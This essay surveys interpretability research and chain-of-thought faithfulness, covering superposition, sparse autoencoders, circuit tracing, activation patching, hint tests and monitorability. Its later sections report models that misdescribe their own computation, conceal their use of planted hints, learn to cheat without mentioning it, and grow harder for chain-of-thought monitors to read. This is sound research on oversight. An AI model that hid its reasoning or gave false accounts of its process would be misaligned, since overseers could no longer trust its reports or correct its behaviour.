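One circuit detects cars. A middle layer of the network has units for windows, car bodies and wheels, which all feed a unit in the next layer. Windows excite this unit when they are near the top of the area it covers, and wheels excite it when they are near the bottom, so it responds most to windows above wheels. This is almost a rule, "if windows are above wheels, then car", but Olah and colleagues read it from trained weights, whereas MYCIN's programmers had to get their rules from specialists. A Grad-CAM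 heat map could show where the car is, but not that the network responds to this arrangement.

Other parts of the network were harder to read. In the layer after the car unit, the network seemed to spread the evidence for cars over several units that mostly detected dogs. Another unit, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A weight leading out of such a unit is hard to turn into a rule, because the rule might be about cats, cars or both.

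### More concepts than units

The leading explanation for these units was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting unrelated concepts share units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that such a network cannot give every concept its own unit. The network can instead give each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity over several units, as in Hinton's family network.

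Suppose a lender's network has to pass the three warning signs through a layer of only two units. It could represent a missed payment (a) as (1, 0), heavy debts (b) as (−0.5, 0.87) and a new job (c) as (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. If several signs are present, the layer holds their sum. To read a sign, the next layer multiplies the activity by that sign's direction, adds the products and sets negative results to 0:

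| Signs present | Activity of the two units | Reading for a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| a | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If an applicant has only one of the signs, it comes through perfectly, but if two are present, both come through weakly. Three cancel out, so this network could not tell the riskiest applicants, who have all three signs, from the safest, who have none. Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once, which is probably true of most text and photographs. It works better with more units, because a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other and so barely interfere.

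In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have units. They trained networks to compress invented features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, a network with two units kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were rare, it could represent all five, each as a direction pointing to one corner of a pentagon.

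The experimenters had designed those features themselves. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test. It starts with a language model that has 8,192 units in one layer, few of them active at a time. A second layer with only 1,024 units then learns to imitate the first. Researchers can watch polysemantic units form in the second layer while knowing which units of the first it had to compress.

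Neither experiment shows that superposition causes the mixed units in a large language model. Barez and colleagues stress that this explanation is still a hypothesis. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), polysemantic units also appear in networks with spare capacity, and nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model.

### Separating the concepts again

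If a layer does hold more concepts than units, a sparse autoencoder, the tool from which De Santis and colleagues took their concepts, might recover them. It has many more units than the layer, and the basic version works like this:

1. Take the layer's activity x for one piece of text.
2. Compute the autoencoder's units as f = ReLU(Wx + p), where W is a table of weights and p a list of constants.
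3. Rebuild the activity as x̂ = q + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>, where d<sub>i</sub> is the direction that unit i stands for, with length 1, and q is another list of constants.
4. Adjust all of these numbers to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises the use of many units, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 units, and mostly studied an autoencoder with 4,096 units. A human rater scored from 0 to 14 how well a description fitted each unit. The median score was 0 for the language model's units and 12 for the autoencoder's.

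The solution with the lowest loss may not match the concepts the network uses, because the loss does not refer to concepts. When a and b are both present in the lender's two-unit layer, the activity is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can rebuild this with one unit for a and one for b, at a penalty of 2λ. But because (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, a single unit for "missed payment and heavy debts" would rebuild it equally well at a penalty of λ. If the pair is common enough, training may produce that unit even if the network never treats the pair as one thing. An engineer who found the unit could wrongly conclude that the network checks for the pair.

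In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Turning up some of these units changed the model's answers in the expected way, which is good evidence that the units' directions affect its output. Optimism about this work later faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different maps of the same model, and that a unit labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text or to something unrelated. Attempts to use the maps, such as to detect lies, generally did no better than simpler methods.

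Thomas Heap and colleagues found another problem in 2025, using much the same check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random. A program wrote a description of each autoencoder unit and tested how well the description predicted the unit's activity. The scores were similar to those for trained models. This may be because text itself has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. Some autoencoder units reflect what a model has learned, but a high average score is not enough to show this.

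### One algorithm read in full

The best-understood algorithm in a trained network comes from a much smaller problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the others, but much later in training it began to answer almost all of the others correctly.

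A clock face shows how the trained network does it. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, the position of 2. The network represents each number x by the sine and cosine of such an angle, wx, and adds angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx) cos(wy) − sin(wx) sin(wy).

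A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer z by cos(w(x + y − z)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when z is the correct remainder.

If the network uses only one step size, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. On the clock, the correct hour scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3 o'clock, score 0.87. If the network also uses steps of 150 degrees, the correct hour scores 1 again but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct hour, 0 for its neighbours and no more than 1 for any other hour. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five step sizes.

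They found the sines and cosines in the weights, and most units in the middle layer followed a formula with a single step size. When they removed one of the five step sizes, the network's answers got worse, but removing the rest of the signal did not damage them. The intermediate values in this explanation match the network's own, so the explanation meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's proposed definition of faithfulness to process.

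Other networks may add differently. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in the same year that changing a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task, one that uses the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. Researchers therefore need to investigate each network separately. The network described above was also an easy case, with a single layer and a task that mathematicians already understood.

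### Swapping internal states

In larger models, researchers usually start with a guess and test it by intervening in the network. In activation patching, for example, they replace the activity of one part with its activity from a run on another input, as He and colleagues did with their 30 small networks. If the answer doesn't change, that part probably doesn't carry the difference between the inputs, though another part may be compensating.

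Kevin Wang and colleagues used this approach in 2022 on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They traced its ability to do this to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

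Atticus Geiger and colleagues had set out a stricter test in 2021, based on a theory called causal abstraction. It compares the network with a symbolic program that is supposed to describe it:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the program on both, then run it on the base again with one intermediate result taken from the source.
3. Do the same in the network, at the place that supposedly holds that result.
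4. Check whether the two outputs agree, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

This test can distinguish the two lending networks from the first section, which no test of inputs and outputs can do. Suppose the program checks the three pairs of signs, and the intermediate result to swap is whether a and b are both present. The first unit of the three-unit network should hold this result, while the closest match in the two-of-three unit is the running total 2a + 2b.

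In this example, the base is an applicant with a missed payment and a new job (a = 1, b = 0, c = 1), and the source is an applicant with no signs. The program's result for the pair a and b is "no" in both runs, so the answer after the swap is still "refuse". The three-unit network still refuses too, because its first unit is 0 in both runs. In the two-of-three unit, the swap changes the running total from 2 to 0, which lowers the full sum from 4 to 2. The unit then approves, so it does not work by checking pairs.

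One swap was enough here because the pair of inputs was well chosen. Across all 64 combinations of base and source, the two-of-three unit agrees with the pair-checking program 54 times, or 84%. It agrees every time with a program that counts a and b, adds c, and compares the total with two. An account can therefore score high on this test and still be false, and the few failures may be more informative than the average score.

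In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied a version of the test to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. The task was to decide whether a price lay between two limits. Under swaps, the model behaved like a program with two intermediate results, one for each limit. Neither result had its own unit, so the researchers used training to find the directions that held the results.

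### When several accounts fit

That search for directions can make the test too easy. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, every network matches every algorithm if the mapping between them can be any function. They also tested language models with random weights, which could not do the task with Mary and John. With a powerful enough mapping, these models still agreed with the program on every swap, because the mapping itself performed the computation that the test was meant to find in the network.

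Most researchers allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This prevents the trivial result but assumes that the network stores its concepts in a similarly simple form. Wu and colleagues' finding about Alpaca depends on such a restriction. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, shows that simplicity is not enough either. They studied networks so small that a program could list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits and several algorithms can fit one network. Some researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for its steps in the network. Neither approach led to a unique explanation, and even a single algorithm could match several places in the network.

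Whether this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants to switch off a behaviour can use any circuit that lets them do so. But someone who must certify that a lending network never uses race has to rule out the other explanations, because race might appear in one of them. Further interventions can rule out some of these explanations, as the well-chosen swap did in the lending example.

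### Tracing an addition

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which builds a diagram of the steps behind one answer. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's ordinary layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder it has many units, few of them active at once, but it learns to predict what a layer computes instead of rebuilding what the layer holds. For one prompt, the program then does the following:

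1. Run the original model and record its activity and its attention weights.
2. Swap in the replacement, hold the attention weights at their recorded values, and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original.
3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes directly to every later unit and to the answer. With the attention weights fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the units that contribute little. People then name the others and group similar ones.

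Finally, the researchers suppress or strengthen some of the named units in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen compares this to studying a mouse by turning off a part and seeing whether the mouse stops doing what that part supposedly does. He also reports that models often select words well before writing them.

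One diagram shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer as roughly 92. Another handles only the last digits, and contains units that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and support an answer ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The model does not work from right to left and carry a digit, as children learn to do.

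When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct and the explanation is convincing, but it is not faithful to the process in the diagram. The model learned to add and to describe addition from different examples, and nothing in training required its descriptions to match its calculations.

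The diagrams leave out a lot. Without corrections, the replacement model gave the same next word as the original on only about half of the prompts. The corrections make up the difference, but they are unexplained numbers, so the diagram doesn't show paths that run through them. And because the attention weights are fixed, the diagram doesn't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Interventions provide good evidence for the two addition paths, but that evidence can't be extended to prompts for which the method found nothing clear.

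### Attention heads that handle variables

Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to symbols. They gave language models made-up words in a pattern such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. The models had to complete the pattern with words they had not seen in the examples. In Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, three groups of attention heads worked in sequence:

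- Heads in early layers represent each word by its place in the pattern, as an A or a B, largely regardless of which word it is.
- Heads in middle layers use the earlier examples to predict whether the next item should be an A or a B.
- Heads in later layers find the word that currently fills that place and copy it to the output.

Patching supports this. If the first group represents places in the pattern, swapping its activity between an ABA prompt and an ABB prompt should make the model follow the other pattern with the same words, and it largely did. Disabling the heads also made the model worse at the task.

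This evidence bears more directly on the 1988 argument about symbols than test scores do. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted parts that keep their identity when they change places, and here one representation of "A" serves for many different words. But the heads only approximate variables, which is closer to what Smolensky expected. The patterns also have only three items, and the study does not show how much ordinary text a model handles this way.

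### A challenge to superposition in October 2026

Cammarata, one of the original circuits researchers, now rejects the explanation he helped to spread. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence and can study a network's own units without first separating them with an autoencoder. He works at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company.

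He starts with unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1. In his new reading, it detects a V shape found in both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Cammarata also found that no later unit uses the combination of dog units that seemed to contain evidence of cars. He knows of no other published example.

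He also retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. People could make sense of almost no units in the original's last layer, but he considers 99% to 100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, units in a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. His smaller networks instead had broader units, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is the strongest part of his case because he changed the architecture and size and observed the results, though it concerns image networks.

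He thinks most of the remaining mixing comes from growth during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think the things it detects are unrelated.

His evidence for language models is preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he counts the positive and negative ends of each unit's range separately and calls them poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak responses are included and on what counts as "one thing".

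In 2023 he and colleagues at OpenAI had interpreted only about 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL. That figure is not directly comparable with the new 90%, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, though some readers took the two as a jump. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new figure for GPT-2 XL itself, which is a closer comparison: about 70% of a random sample of 500 units had one main meaning. The chance error is about four percentage points, but a larger uncertainty is that a stricter judge might disagree about the meanings.

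Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two more replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, although Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, had described the field's success stories as rising fast. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals.

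Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because labelling a unit falls far short of explaining what the network does with it. There is also a theoretical reason why neither side is right everywhere. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that when few concepts occur at once in the data and activity cannot be negative, the best code for a network with enough units gives concepts their own units. With too few units, the best code spreads each concept over several.

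### The technical paper and later tests

Goodfire published a technical companion on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and report three main results:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of unit activity each time the model ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so most of what matters happens when units are strongly active.
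- The majority of units had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others. The researchers identified roles from the earlier units that drive a unit and the later units that use it, not just from the texts that activate it.
- Programs wrote descriptions of the units, and a language model used these to judge whether a unit would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

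The last test is fairly easy, because a description such as "Colorado" is enough to tell a passage about Denver from a random one. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a unit's activity word by word where it was strongly active. Replacing the real activity with the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the unit off. This is much better evidence, because the description has to be good enough for the model to run on activity simulated from it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests.

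The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts these results are based on. People want to understand a model's internals mainly to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The critic would like to see the same tests on gibberish, invented patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts meant to break its safeguards. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

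Two further studies from November looked at what units do to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in a Llama model supports the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This unit looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but it adds the same thing to the output each time. They also found that changing a fact usually takes many units, though most of those units represent something related to the fact.

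*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested groups of units instead of single ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, groups of at most 128 units were both necessary and sufficient, within at least one layer, for the model's behaviour on 10.3% of new prompts. The behaviours included grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. The method found no such group for the other prompts.

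Nanda's other worry is that someone can label each unit in such a combination correctly and still miss what the units do together. The lender's case is a small example. A person can know that the three inputs mean a missed payment, heavy debts and a new job, but they can't tell which applicants the lender refuses until they also know that the weights are equal and the threshold is 3.

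## Explanations that language models write, from 2022

Researchers can study a network's units to try to work out what it is doing, or they can have a language model write out its reasoning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that large language models solved more problems when the prompt included worked examples with written steps. Given such examples, the model writes its own steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers later trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without such examples.

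Asked about the lender's applicant, a reasoning model might write that the applicant has missed a payment, owes more than half of a year's income and has held the same job for a long time, and that two warning signs are enough for a refusal. The trace appears to have returned, since the network writes its steps in words that people can read.

However, MYCIN's trace listed the rules that had produced its conclusion, whereas a language model's answer need not follow from the reasoning it writes. The model writes one word at a time, computing each from everything before it, including the application and its own earlier reasoning. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but so can the application directly. After writing "two signs are enough for a refusal", the model could still write "approve". The applicant's address could also lead to a refusal even though the written reasoning discusses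 the debts. Systems that pass the text to a solver prevent such mismatches in the solver's part of the work, but an ordinary chain of thought does not.

Even so, many researchers treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

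### Three ways the text can be unfaithful

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three failures, each of which needs its own kind of test:

| Failure | How it might happen at the lender | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation: the text justifies an answer the model already had | The address decides the answer, and the text cites the debts | Plant something that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
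| Scaffolding: the model needs to write, but the words do not describe its computation | Writing about the debts gives the network time to weigh the address | Cut or alter the text, and check whether the answer changes as it should |
| Hidden code: the wording carries information that readers cannot see | "Unpaid" leads to a refusal and "missed" to an approval | Reword the text, and check whether accuracy falls |

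A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, its answer might depend heavily on the text it wrote, even though that text leaves out the decisive fact.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought itself. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

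In one test, the researchers cut off each chain of reasoning after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. In another, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there. For example, one question says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

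The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns show how often the answer differed from the original one, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer changed by a cut | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
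| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its text for algebra but mostly ignored it for easy science questions, which it could answer without it. On the logic problems, the text affected many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

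Lanham and colleagues found little sign of the other two failures. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots let the model do as much computation but did not improve its accuracy. Having another model reword the reasoning made almost no difference, so the exact wording probably carried no hidden information.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the model with 175 billion. With sums, the text also mattered less for larger models and for easier problems. Lanham and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model.

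These results are now dated, because current reasoning models write far more than four sentences and their developers train them to use what they write. The tests also cannot establish, for any model, whether the text accurately describes the steps behind the answer. If cutting the text changes the answer, the answer depends on the text, but the text may still misdescribe the steps. If the answer stays the same, the text may still be accurate, because the network could have carried out the same steps internally before it wrote them down. Lanham and colleagues had no independent account of the internal process to compare with the text.

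### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for rationalisation in 2023 by adding a bias to the prompt, for instance arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models' answers moved towards the biased option, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the pattern. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that some of the question's influence on the answer must have bypassed the written reasoning. Otherwise, two prompts that led to similar reasoning would also have led to similar answers, and they did not.

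In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often reasoning models admit to using a hint. The test works like this:

1. Record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion or a line of hidden data.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

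*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the share as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, several of them released between late 2025 and early 2026. He used six kinds of hint and 498 questions, which took 41,832 runs and produced 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to another person's opinion.

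The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same cases using three methods, and the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A difference of a few points between models, or between Young's results and Chen's, therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss for this reason.

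Which text the user sees also matters. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of cases had an acknowledgement in the reasoning but not in the answer, and the reverse almost never happened. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the counts don't support so strong a claim, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, an applicant who receives only the answer would get the less complete account.

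*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It tests this by taking cases that failed the hint test and replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text had contributed to it, and the paper counts the case as faithful. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from a missing hint that the text played no part, but it helps the applicant less. If the address tipped the decision and the text discusses only debts, the text may well have contributed to the refusal, but it still omits the fact the applicant would need to contest it.

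### When the task cannot be done without the text

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is (A)" without any written reasoning, so it has little need to mention the hint. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore made the hints harder to follow in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025. The study used mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice letters, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

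METR used 131 kinds of clue. In a harder one, a note in a program's records gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model had to count the characters and then add to get 4,056. METR first measured whether each model could solve each clue without writing anything. Across 21,272 runs with clues the models could not solve this way, it found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

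METR's standard was looser than Chen's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 to the 16, and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the model shows every step of the calculation, even though it lies about where the numbers came from. When METR used a stricter standard that required acknowledging the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues.

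That may be enough for someone watching for misuse of a clue. METR gave another language model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the solver had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did almost as well on easy clues, for which the reasoning was often unfaithful.

The experiment was partly artificial. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR used a prompt that made them use one nearly every time, which may also have made them mention clues more often. METR tried to offset this with prompts that encouraged concealment, and the results held when the encouragement was modest.

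### A useful property that could disappear

METR measured monitorability, which is how well a person or program reading the text can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a misleading text can still contain enough clues to reveal the cheating.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for relying on a model's chain of thought. Its 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper calls monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the opportunity is fragile because a change in training rewards could make the text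 less informative, and new designs could let models reason in numbers instead of words.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that badly specified rewards can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and lists other known threats, including one that comes from monitoring itself. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

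### An influence that leaves no steps

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) points to a gap in the argument that necessary text is informative. A model may need to write to reach an answer without needing to mention everything that affects that answer.

In one of their tasks, a model chooses among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. To find out whether a fact matters, they ran the model many times with the fact in the prompt and many times without it. If p<sub>1</sub> is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p<sub>0</sub> the rate without it, then at least

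R = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub>

of the correct answers depended on the fact. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on sex. If the text gives sex as a reason in only 2% of the correct answers, it does so at a tenth of the minimum rate. Bürger and colleagues use this ratio, capped at 1, as their score. They considered the text necessary only if the model's chance of the right answer without it was below 1%.

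For Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model often began its reasoning by repeating the whole list of facts, but it almost never gave either of these as a reason for its answer. The model had no answer before it wrote its reasoning, so rationalisation cannot explain the omission.

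They then checked whether these facts had affected the answer without changing the written reasoning. They took reasoning the model had written without the fact, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and then added the fact to the prompt. This produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the other field. Most of the influence therefore came from changes in the written reasoning, even though it did not mention the fact.

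This is compatible with METR's result. A model that has to count characters and add 4,002 must store the intermediate results somewhere, so they appear in the text. A patient's sex can influence many small judgements without needing a separate step. Bürger and colleagues suspect that text becomes reliable when a factor takes up many consecutive steps, but they have not tested this. They studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights, and the score depends on their assumption that any sizeable influence deserves a mention. The finding is still worrying for the lender, because an applicant's sex could influence a decision without adding a step.

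### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite cases. In the first, models looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. The researchers found a direction in one model's internal activity associated with reporting a flaw, and removed it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. The difference is modest evidence that the step the model stated corresponded to something in its internal activity.

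Three language models then judged the reasoning as a jury. They had the code, the answer and the correct solution, but their ratings exactly matched the human ratings only 42% of the time. Rating every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the human ratings. Across three models under study, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong, so a readable text is of limited use to a monitor that cannot judge whether it is correct.

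In the second case, a monitor identified which answers an authority's hint had changed. But a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the monitor may have gained nothing from the reasoning, and its success is no evidence that the reasoning was faithful. Seven kinds of internal analysis also failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change.

Developers of the leading models publish some figures of both kinds. Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. In its recent reports, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. The three companies use different, mostly private tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare or repeat them.

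Language models appear to be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning was still legible.

### Asking a model about its own states

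A chain of thought is mostly about the problem, but a user can also ask a model about itself. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school instead of the two paths in their diagram. Models learn from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so a fluent report about an internal state may be an imitation of that writing. Someone can check such a report only if they know what the state was.

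In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, got around this difficulty by putting the state there himself. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

1. Record the network's activity for a prompt that involves some concept, and subtract its activity for comparable prompts that do not. The difference is a direction that stands for the concept.
2. Start a new conversation about something else and add this direction to the activity of one layer.
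3. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought, and if so, what the thought is about.
4. Compare the answers with those from runs without an injection.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The model reported nothing when the injection was too weak, and its output became incoherent when the injection was too strong. False reports were rare in runs without an injection. In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

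In a second experiment, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researchers also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the visible conversation. The reason was still invented, because the researchers had chosen the word.

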